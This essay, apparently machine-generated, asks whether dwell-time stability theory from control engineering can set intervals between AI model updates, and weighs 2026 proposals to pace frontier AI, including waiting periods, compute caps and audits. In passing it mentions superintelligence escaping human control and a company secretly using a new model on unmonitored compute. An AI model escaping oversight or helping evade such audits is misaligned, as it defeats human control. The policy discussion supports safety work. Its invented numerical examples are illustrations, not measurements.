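Even for the stroke detector, a minimum that every version meets might not protect patients from the effects of switching. Suppose each version misses 8% of strokes, and doctors who have learned which kinds the current version tends to miss catch three-quarters of those, so 2% go unnoticed. An update then misses a different 8%. If doctors keep checking for the old kinds and catch only a quarter of the new misses, 6% of strokes go unnoticed until doctors adjust, although the device still detects 92%.

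## Whether the dwell-time formula can be applied to AI releases

Doctors need time to learn what a new version of the stroke detector misses, so a hospital might ask how long to wait between updates. The dwell-time formula, ln μ / λ, seems to give that waiting time, but no one has established the jump factor μ or the decay rate λ for any deployed AI model. Invented values can still show how long a wait the formula would give.

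### An invented example

Suppose the measured disturbance halves every 10 days while one version stays in service, so λ is about 0.069 per day. If an update can double the disturbance (μ = 2), the next update must come more than 10 days later. If an update can multiply the disturbance by at most 1.1, about 1.4 days are enough.

Splitting a large update into small ones does not by itself shorten the wait, because the formula limits the total change per unit of time. Seven updates with a factor of 1.1 multiply to 1.1<sup>7</sup>, or 1.95, and together they need about 9.6 days, as long as a single update with a factor of 1.95. Splitting can even lengthen the wait. If a company adds an instruction to a system prompt and later removes it, with a factor of 1.1 each time, the two changes need about 2.8 days, although the model ends up exactly as it began. Small updates help only if the company checks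 the results after each one and stops when they are bad.

The formula also gives the largest jump factor that a given update interval allows. The table uses the invented half-life of 10 days and, for comparison, the 17 weeks that Ray and colleagues' parking data imply for drivers in San Francisco.

| Time between updates | Largest μ, half-life of 10 days | Largest μ, half-life of 17 weeks |
|---|---|---|
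| 5 hours (Cursor's cycle) | 1.015 | 1.001 |
| 24 days (Anthropic's average gap between launches) | 5.3 | 1.15 |
| 8 weeks (the newest Claude Opus) | 48.5 | 1.39 |

Without a measured decay rate, the formula can't show whether eight weeks is generous or far too short.

### A state that someone can measure

Nakamura and colleagues, whose filter enforces a minimum hold time, assume that the program choosing the controllers observes the whole state and knows how it changes. An AI company can read its users' stored memory and conversation logs, but it can't see their habits or what happened to the code they copied elsewhere. The researchers' algorithm also replays each disturbance on the controllers that were not running, to work out how well each would have performed. Nobody can replay a user's week with a different model, because the user's later messages depend on the earlier replies.

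The theory fits better when a language model helps run a machine. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes systems in which the language model resets a conventional controller's targets or limits every few seconds or minutes, while the controller makes the fast adjustments that keep the machine stable. These are switched systems, and engineers can measure much of their state, such as positions and speeds.

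Du and Chan write that language models have "no native stability properties", so the stability has to come from the controller. If the controller, given ideal settings, could tolerate small errors in its commands, and the language model's settings were rarely far from ideal, the machine should stay within some distance of its desired state. Du and Chan call these requirements "a design template, not a theorem", because each system has to satisfy them in its own way. The distance grows with the language model's errors and with the time between its decisions. A longer hold can therefore do harm here, because a bad setting stays in force longer.

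### A shared desired condition

The dwell-time formula assumes that every version has the same rest point, where the disturbance is zero. The stroke detector violates this assumption. Once doctors have adjusted to a version, 2% of strokes go unnoticed, and an update raises the figure to 6%. The disturbance is only the part above the settled 2%, so the update raises it from zero to 4 percentage points. No finite jump factor turns zero into 4 (the factor of 3 between 2% and 6% compares the total rates, not the disturbances), so the formula cannot give a waiting time.

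A more realistic rule would let each update multiply the existing disturbance by μ and also add a fixed amount c. If every version stays for a time τ, and τ is longer than ln μ / λ, the disturbance just after an update eventually stays at or below about

c / (1 − μe<sup>−λτ</sup>)

Longer intervals lower this limit, but never below c, because even people who have fully adjusted to the old version must adjust to the new one.

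Suppose that every update to the stroke detector resets the disturbance to 4 points, and that the disturbance then halves every 10 days. Over time, it averages about 2.9 points with an update every 10 days and 1.0 point with one every eight weeks. Waiting longer between updates reduces the harm gradually, with no threshold beyond which it disappears.

People may also disagree about what the desired condition is. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a disagreement over the company's coding agent. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays for most tasks at the medium setting, but they could not establish which difference mattered more. Users complained that they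 preferred the higher intelligence, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

### Stability in real use

The theorem also requires every version to recover from disturbances in the setting where people use it. On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the reasoning to be cleared again at every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and trials by Anthropic staff.

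The bug was live for 15 days. An affected session kept losing reasoning until it ended, so it could not recover by itself.

Customers' software may also affect how well a new model recovers from a corrupted history. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, one user query often passes through several model calls, such as a safety check, a step that rewrites the query, and a step that formats the answer. A model that recovers well alone might not recover when another step keeps feeding the corruption back to it. The model's developer rarely has each customer's software to test this.

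### The size of the jump and the speed of recovery

Abbas and colleagues propose measuring how much an update changes a system by the share of test requests for which the type of outcome changes, for example from answering to refusing, or from refusing to taking an action. This share could serve as a rough guide to the size of an update, but it is not a jump factor, because it misses changes in the content of an answer and counts improvements as well as harm.

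It is also an average over requests, whereas μ is a worst case over states. Suppose an update changes the outcome of 1% of requests, all from users whose stored memory contains a false entry. The measure would be small, but the jump for those users could be very large.

The length of an edit is no better a guide. On 16 April, Anthropic added a short instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the length of the model's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. In a broader set of tests run later, the instruction lowered performance on one test by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

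The slowest part of the state determines λ. Customers might retune their prompts within a week and change their habits within months, but a false memory entry stays until somebody deletes it. With such an entry in the state, λ is zero and no wait is long enough. A company could leave permanent errors out of its measure and calculate a wait for the rest, but then the guarantee would not cover the small losses that add up from version to version.

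### One active version at a time

The formula assumes that one mode is active at each moment and that somebody knows when it changes. Outsiders often don't know which model version is active or when it changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model developers and seven hosting companies disclose. Seven of the developers also run chatbots, and none identifies the exact dated version its chatbot uses. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for its developer service through ten releases in 19 months, so a customer who recorded only the name would have counted no switches.

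Old versions also stay in use on other companies' services. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Filter versions can also overlap. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform that runs several at once and can return to an earlier one instantly.

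If users share nothing, each user can count as a separate switched system with its own record of switches. This no longer works when colleagues edit the same code with different versions of the AI. The mode is then the mix of versions in use, and a gradual rollout passes through many modes as users move from the old version to the new one.

Switches also depend on the state, because companies change models in response to what users report. The theorem still holds, because it covers any timing that respects the limit on switching. But when a model has problems, companies are under pressure to switch more often than the limit allows. The Claude Code report lists six changes between 4 March and 20 April, separated by 22, 12, 3, 6 and 4 days. The two shortest gaps both ended with a correction. OpenAI likewise restored the earlier GPT-4o within days because the new version was behaving badly.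 Customers and automatic routers also switch models, so no single company controls the average time between switches.

### Estimating the two numbers

A company could try to estimate μ and λ from a staggered rollout:

1. Choose one measure of harm that applies to every version, such as the share of code edits that users later have to undo.
2. Assign users at random to groups. One group keeps the old version, and the others get the new one on different dates.
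3. Track the measure in every group, and subtract the result for the old-version group to remove the effects of holidays and other outside events.
4. Estimate μ from the increase at the switch and λ from how fast that increase fades.

Suppose the updated group has 3 points more harm than the old-version group just after the switch, 1.5 points more after 10 days and 0.75 points more after 20. The disturbance is then halving every 10 days. If the difference instead levels off at 1 point, the new version is worse by 1 point, and only the excess above that is fading.

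The jump factor is harder to estimate, because an update can multiply an old disturbance and add a new one at the same time. Suppose one group's disturbance rises from 1 point to 3.5 across an update, while another's rises from 3 points to 6.5. Each extra point before the update becomes 1.5 points after it, so the jump factor μ is 1.5 and the fixed addition c is 2. Dividing each group's disturbance after the update by its disturbance before would overestimate μ, giving 3.5 for the first group and about 2.2 for the second.

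With a half-life of 10 days and a μ of 1.5, updates must be more than 5.8 days apart. The fixed addition still matters even at longer intervals, because the disturbance after each update can approach 8 points if updates come every 10 days, and 3.2 points if they come every 20.

To separate μ from c, the company needs groups of users with different amounts of disturbance when an update arrives. It could give some users two updates 5 days apart and others the same two updates 30 days apart. This trial would also directly test whether a shorter gap does more harm.

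Switchback experiments, which repeatedly turn a change on and off for a whole system, face a related problem. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that compares two ways of assigning drivers. The better method leaves drivers well placed, so the worse one looks unusually good just after it takes over. Because of such carryover, cutting the error to a tenth takes an experiment about 1,000 times as long, compared with 100 times without carryover. Discarding the data from a period after each switch removes most of this disadvantage, but a company that wants to estimate μ and λ needs those data. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) describes how to use a series of experiments to find how long carryover lasts.

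Hu and Wager's method does not require anyone to observe the state, which would suit AI products. But it assumes that the influence of the past shrinks by at least a fixed factor in every period, whichever setting is active. If that is true, the effect of any difference in history fades under every schedule, and switching cannot cause instability. An experiment that relies on this assumption therefore cannot test whether frequent updates are safe.

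Measurement also takes time. *Adaptive Control of Unknown Linear Switched Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (Laurent, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates unknown modes from a sliding window of recent data. If the window spans a switch, the estimate may match neither the old mode nor the new one, so the paper requires each mode to last at least as long as the window. In its simulation, the window covers 25 steps and each mode lasts 30. Similarly, if a company needs four weeks of data to measure a version, it has to keep that version for at least four weeks, even if stability requires only one week.

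### What would bias the estimates

Several likely errors would make the required wait look too short:

| What happens | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|
| The company updates when complaints peak, has no randomly chosen comparison group, and the peak would have passed anyway | μ too low, λ too high |
| Users whom the update harms stop using the product | λ too high |
| Users on the old version work with documents that the new version damaged | μ too low |

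Averaging across users causes a similar error. Suppose an update affects all users equally at first, and the disturbance then halves every 5 days for 90% of them and every 50 days for the rest. After 10 days, the average disturbance has fallen to 31% of its initial level, which corresponds to a half-life of about 6 days. For a jump factor of 2, the formula would give a wait of about 6 days, but the slowest 10% of users need 50 days.

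When changes overlap, it is hard to tell which one caused an effect. The three changes to Claude Code affected different groups of users on different dates, and Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". At first the company could hardly distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments also made the reasoning bug difficult to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find its cause. It has since promised gradual rollouts and soak periods (time to observe a change before it goes further) for any change that might reduce intelligence. These could supply useful data on μ and λ if the company assigned users to groups at random and kept one group on the old version.

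Such studies would be even harder for outsiders. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine developers have terms of service that prohibit benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

### How authors qualify the transfer to AI

Goujon applies the theory to agents that run a company's computer systems. In his example with eight modes, an agent may reverse a decision only if that improves the result by at least 10%. With his other assumptions, the formula from Hespanha and Morse's supervisor gives an average hold of about 12 seconds. The 10% rule would produce this hold, but the hold the system needs would still have to be found separately. His λ is also a different quantity, the rate at which old errors lose weight in the supervisor's scores.

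Goujon treats the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a proof, because it rests on assumptions that "nothing establishes for an agent". He suggests starting ranges, such as 30 seconds to 5 minutes in finance, but acknowledges that they do not follow from the example. With the same constants, a 5-minute hold would require an improvement of about 1,000%.

Goujon also warns against reacting too slowly. In his simplest model, an agent corrects a gap at a rate proportional to the gap's size some time ago. Any swings in the gap die out only if the correction strength multiplied by the delay is less than π/2. At a strength of 0.1 per day, for example, any delay over about 16 days would make the swings grow. Goujon presents this model too as a heuristic, but it gives a reason not to assume that a longer wait is always the cautious choice.

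By analogy, Goujon would also delay changes that give agents more freedom until the minimum hold has passed, but let restrictions take effect at once, reasoning that a refusal creates no new security risk. The stability theorem does not support this exception, because a restriction is also a switch. In one of his own examples, a program mistakes a surge of visitors for an attack and blocks them. A second program shuts down servers that now seem unnecessary, and the visitors then return to a system with too little capacity.

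Eslami and Yu use constants that may be hard to verify for language models, and they leave methods for estimating these constants to future work. They also simplify by setting the ambiguity of instructions in ordinary language to zero, which leaves out much of what a chatbot has to deal with. Du and Chan call the lack of formal stability proofs the central open problem for language models in control systems.

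### What holds without the numbers

Even without values for μ and λ, the formula shows that larger changes, slower recovery and shorter intervals between updates all weaken its guarantee. A company that cannot wait longer between updates can instead make them more alike, clear damaged state when switching versions, or repair errors faster.

These directions apply to the guarantee, and a real system may behave differently. A longer hold can even make a stable system unstable, as with the two spirals and in performative prediction. So a company that changes its release interval still has to test what happens over several switches.

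Such a test needs neither μ nor λ, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of versions. *AI Assurance* reports that providers retire hosted models within 12 to 18 months of their general release. If a product line gets a new version every eight weeks, about six to ten versions are in service at once. Ten versions allow 90 different single switches and 810 sequences of two switches, including those that return to the first version. The company could use its usage logs to find the sequences that customers actually follow and test those first, starting each version with the memory and files left by the previous ones.

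## Rules on the timing of releases

Nobody can yet calculate a safe interval between AI releases, but lawmakers now have a proposal for a waiting period measured in days. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined five principles for laws on frontier models, the most capable models in existence, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One principle is a delay between finishing a model and using it to improve later models. This delay resembles a dwell time but works differently.

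### What the waiting period would restrict

Amodei is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. AI companies have used models for routine parts of this work for years. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, and that successor might build another, without any human taking part in the work or understanding it. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

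*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a proposal for a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models.

Anthropic is trying a shorter, self-imposed wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that Amodei considers even a short wait enough to keep a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation.

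Safety and security staff can use the new model from the first day of the wait (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Capability researchers can keep using the previous model, and the company can sell the new one to the public. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Parekh says that pause will last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve.

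The rule would also exclude most ordinary updates, because it covers only models that are significantly more capable. None of the three changes to Claude Code that Anthropic reversed in the spring would have required a wait.

### How far the waits would slow AI progress

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a computer model of how quickly AI might automate AI research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) used the group's modelling to estimate the effect of the waits, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the latest version of the model to estimate their effect on when superintelligence (ASI) arrives. The superintelligence figures in the table come from Gould and Bostock, and the rest come from Lifland.

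| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | AI research fully automated | About 2 months |
| Wait of 60–90 days | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Wait of 14 days | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks |
| Wait of 14 days | Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks |
| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days |

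The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent because both rest on the same group's modelling. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. A rule that covered only significantly stronger models would leave gaps and probably have less effect.

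The delays are short because research does not stop during a wait. As Gould and Bostock explain, it continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that research speed is proportional to the capability C of the best model that researchers may use, and that a rule makes them wait w days for each new one:

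dC/dt = k C(t − w)

With no wait, C grows at the rate k. With a wait, it settles to a slower rate r, where r = k e<sup>−rw</sup>.

If capability would double every 180 days without a wait, then with a 60-day wait the researchers' model is always about 83% as capable as the newest one, so their research runs at about 83% of full speed. Capability then doubles every 218 days. An eightfold gain takes about 654 days instead of 540, a delay of 114 days. With a 14-day wait, the delay is 28 days.

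The total delay is longer than the wait because every doubling takes longer. For a short wait w, the total delay is roughly w times the natural logarithm of the total gain, or about 2.08w for an eightfold gain. Faster underlying progress barely changes this delay, but the same number of days then holds back a larger jump in capability.

The example assumes that research speed depends entirely on AI models, but it also depends on the computing power available for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation in which progress in AI software is proportional to

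labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

If using an older model reduced research labour, including work by AI models, by 17%, progress would slow by only about 10%. Tadepalli also attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, whereas the evaluation group METR estimated 80%. A rule about which model does the research can achieve less if that share is smaller.

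Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model from November to January. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland's modelling suggests it would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2–3 days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because researchers can improve their methods while the training run waits, and then start it with better ones.

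People who fear that superintelligent AI would escape human control consider delays of this length far too short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had called in September for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up, and had suggested that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that a 60-day wait would gain about four months. Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, calculates a total delay of only 6 × 14 = 84 days, even assuming six more generations of Claude and no progress during the waits. Lifland welcomes the idea of waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. An earlier proposal from his group, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), included a nine-month lag.

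### Why a delay is not a dwell time

A dwell time sets a minimum gap between model switches, while a fixed delay makes every switch later without changing the gaps. Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every 25 days, about as often as Anthropic launched models between February and October. The table compares a 60-day delay with a rule that the company's researchers must use each model for at least 60 days before switching.

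| Model finished | Enters research with a 60-day delay | Enters research with a 60-day minimum hold |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 60 | Day 0 |
| Day 25 | Day 85 | Skipped |
| Day 50 | Day 110 | Day 60 |
| Day 75 | Day 135 | Skipped |
| Day 100 | Day 160 | Day 120 |

With the delay, the researchers still get a new model every 25 days. If switching at that pace caused instability, the rule would only postpone it by two months.

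A delay that applies to only some models can even bring switches closer together. Suppose a much stronger model is ready on day 0 but has to wait until day 60, and a minor update not covered by the rule is ready on day 58. The researchers would then switch models twice in two days. Without the rule, the switches would have been 58 days apart.

A law could turn the delay into a dwell time by starting a new wait every time a model enters use. It could also forbid the company from training the next model until the current model's wait is over, so that switches would be at least as far apart as the wait plus the training time.

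annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, considers that second option and rejects it. The post proposes that a company file a hash of each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) with an auditor, and then use the checkpoint only for safety testing for X days. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90. Training would continue meanwhile, so a company that filed a checkpoint every five days could start using a new one every five days once the first wait was over. Blocking the training as well would give companies a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. It would also let improved methods pile up until the next run, an effect that annawang calls an algorithmic overhang.

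The overhang also affects stability. In the dwell-time formula, ln μ / λ, a longer interval helps only if the jump factor μ does not grow in step with it. With the minimum hold in the table, each switch skips a model and so combines the changes from two. If each change could double a disturbance, the two together could quadruple it, which would double the required hold.

Even a true 60-day dwell time would guarantee stability only if, while one model stayed in charge of the research, errors faded from the code, training data and test results it would leave to the next model. Staff may find and fix errors during a hold, but a model that makes the same kind of error every day keeps adding new ones. Nobody has measured whether staff fix errors faster than the model adds them. The rule also does little to stabilize customers' stored memory and habits, because it doesn't limit how often a company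 changes its public products.

### Other reasons to wait

A waiting period gives testers time to find a fault before the faulty model has shaped its successor. This is a better argument for waiting than those that depend on switching. Suppose a fault shows up at random, on average once in 20 days of testing. The chance of seeing it is about 50% in 14 days, 95% in 60 and 99% in 90. More testers could find many faults sooner, but some faults take time to develop however many people are looking. annawang suggests that X may have to rise because stronger models have problems that are harder to find in short tests, such as those that arise in long tasks, in stored memory, or when many copies work together.

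If the testers find a problem, the company can discard the model without having to search its successor's code and training data for damage. The wait protects against missed faults and inherited errors only if serious testing takes place during it, and it works as well for a single model as for a long series.

How a company uses a delay may matter more than the delay's length. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the pretraining delay helped Anthropic move staff into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That would make the delay useful even if it held back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

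An economic model leads to a similar conclusion. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator who wants to lower the chance of catastrophe while limiting both the services that customers lose and the delay to new capabilities. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts it to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases, capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, and the chance of catastrophe is within one percentage point of that under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody knows, but they are a reason to ask a company that accepts a waiting period how much safety work it will do during that time.

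### The case for frequent small releases

Software engineers have argued for years that frequent, small releases are safer than rare, large ones. The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people who build software. Its 2024 report sorted respondents' teams into four groups by how quickly they delivered changes and how often those changes failed.

| Group | How often the team releases | Releases that need urgent repair | Time to recover |
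|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Several times a day | 5% | Under an hour |
| High | Once a day to once a week | 20% | Under a day |
| Medium | Once a week to once a month | 10% | Under a day |
| Low | Once a month to once every six months | 40% | A week to a month |

A team that releases often can have more failures than one that releases rarely, yet spend far less time in failure. A team that releases three times a day, with a 5% failure rate and an hour to recover, would average 4.5 failures over 30 days, lasting 4.5 hours in total. A team that releases once a month, with a 40% failure rate and a week to recover, would average only 0.4 failures over the same period, but about 67 hours in failure.

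These are correlations in a survey, so they can't show that releasing more often makes a team more reliable. Good automated tests both allow frequent releases and prevent failures. Teams that can easily reverse their mistakes, such as those that run websites, can take the risk of releasing more often than teams that make medical devices. More frequent releases also didn't always go with fewer failures in the table, since the medium group released less often than the high group but had half its failure rate.

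DORA's findings on AI coding tools indirectly support making small changes. In 2024, it estimated that a 25% rise in a team's use of AI was associated with a 7.2% fall in the stability of its releases. It suggested that AI makes it easy to write more code at once, and that larger changes are riskier. Its 2025 report found that teams using more AI now delivered faster, but their releases were still less stable.

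The clearest advantage of a small release is that its faults are easier to trace. If a release contains only one change, engineers know which change to examine. If it combines 16 changes and one of them is faulty, they can find it in four tests by repeatedly halving the list of changes. If the fault comes from two changes acting together, as may have happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, there are 120 pairs to consider.

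Small releases make faults easier to find only if the gap between releases is longer than the time a fault takes to appear. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, a harm that takes three days to appear could come from any of about 14 versions. Claude Code's overlapping changes caused the same difficulty at a much slower pace. A chatbot's effects on its users could take months to appear.

Small releases also do not by themselves reduce the total amount of change, which the dwell-time formula limits. Ten updates that each multiply a disturbance by 1.1 count as much as one that multiplies it by 2.6.

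Being able to release quickly is still valuable because it shortens repairs. A team that can undo a bad change in an hour has a much higher decay rate λ than one that needs a week, at least for damage that a repair can reverse, and a higher λ lowers the required hold. But a company loses this benefit if it uses its faster release process to make more changes. For stability, it would be best to release fixes quickly and everything else slowly.

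### Comparing the designs

The rules that a company or a government might adopt differ mainly in what somebody has to measure.

| Rule | What someone must measure | Does it space changes apart? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay before use | The date on which training ended | No | Research continues on the old model |
| Fixed interval between changes | The date of the last change | Yes | The same for small and large changes |
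| Wait scaled to the size of the change | The size of each change | Yes | Changes that look small can have large effects |
| Budget of change per period | The size of each change | On average | The company may use the whole budget at once |
| Release once effects settle | The effects of the last change | Yes, if they fade slowly | Slow harms can look settled |

A fixed interval between releases is the easiest rule to enforce, but it needs an exception for repairs. Without one, the rule would keep a harmful version in service until the next release date, a flaw that Hespanha and Morse avoided in their supervisor. Under annawang's proposal, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. The exception must be hard to abuse, or a company could label every update a repair.

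Scaling the wait to the size of the change follows the dwell-time formula most closely. Small changes would need only short waits, and developers would gain nothing by splitting a large change into smaller ones. But size is hard to measure, because a short edit can have a large effect, as one did in Claude Code.

A budget limits total change directly. If the updates in a period of length t have jump factors μ₁ to μ<sub>N</sub>, the derivation of the dwell-time formula gives

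V(t) ≤ μ₁μ₂ ⋯ μ<sub>N</sub> e<sup>−λt</sup> V(0)

If a rule keeps the product of the factors at or below K e<sup>bt</sup> in every period of length t, with b less than λ, the disturbance shrinks in the long run at a rate of at least λ − b. K allows for bursts, like the chatter bound in an average dwell time. If a disturbance halves every 10 days, it halves three times in 30, so over the long run the factors must multiply to less than 8 per 30 days. That allows one update with a factor of 7, or twenty with a factor of 1.1. An urgent repair could be released immediately and count against later updates.

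Nobody can yet measure jump factors for AI models, so a practical budget would have to limit something else. The nearest proposal is a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the rapid advance they expect once AI automates AI research) by about a year. Their example company starts with 64% of its computing power in capability research. Cutting that to 15% would roughly halve progress in Tadepalli's equation if labour stayed the same, compared with a slowdown of about 10% from the older model in the earlier example.

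Research output can still grow under a cap, because the cap limits only the computing power that goes in. If better methods doubled what researchers learned from each unit of computing power, the same 15% would allow twice as much change. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. Ignoring political feasibility, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has longer-term benefits. They also discuss a freeze, which would bar models above a set capability level from AI research altogether. A freeze would set no interval, because it would stop any further switch to a stronger model in that work.

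The last rule in the table lets a company release the next version once the effects of the current one have settled. In principle this is better than any fixed schedule, because it adapts to fast and slow recoveries. But it depends on what the company monitors. Complaints, for example, may be low because users have left or because a slow harm has not yet begun. Lasting damage never settles, so the rule would also need a maximum wait or an exception for repairs. Where each release changes the behaviour that the next one learns from, waiting for people to settle can create instability, as in some of the retraining examples.

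Rules that depend on judgement are also open to dispute. Lifland thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, but expects its decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is so immature. A fixed number of days is cruder, but a company and a regulator are less likely to disagree about it.

They could still disagree about whether the company had obeyed the rule, because a company could secretly use a new model for research on computers that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a rule on internal use needs outside auditors to verify how a company uses its computing power.

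A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater capabilities." annawang's version prevents this by comparing every checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait, so small gains add up until the rule applies, much as they did under Anthropic's former trigger for new assessments.

### Opposition to slowing down

Other critics object to slowing AI development at all. Parekh reports that several rival executives quickly endorsed Amodei's September call for a slower pace, but that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and that Washington then dismissed the call as a hoax. Amodei himself opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

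Leicht (2026, *Putting Pacing Into Practice*) also thinks that halting progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. He is more open to adjusting the speed of progress, but says that nobody has worked out what this means in practice and that many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed. He expects policymakers to adopt a flawed mechanism unless supporters develop better ones.

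Competition with China is the hardest objection to answer when setting the length of a waiting period. According to Parekh, Amodei says the US lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese companies kept their pace, a delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which a waiting period does not reduce. That advantage could shrink if export controls on chips failed, or matter less if China pooled its computing power and the United States could not.
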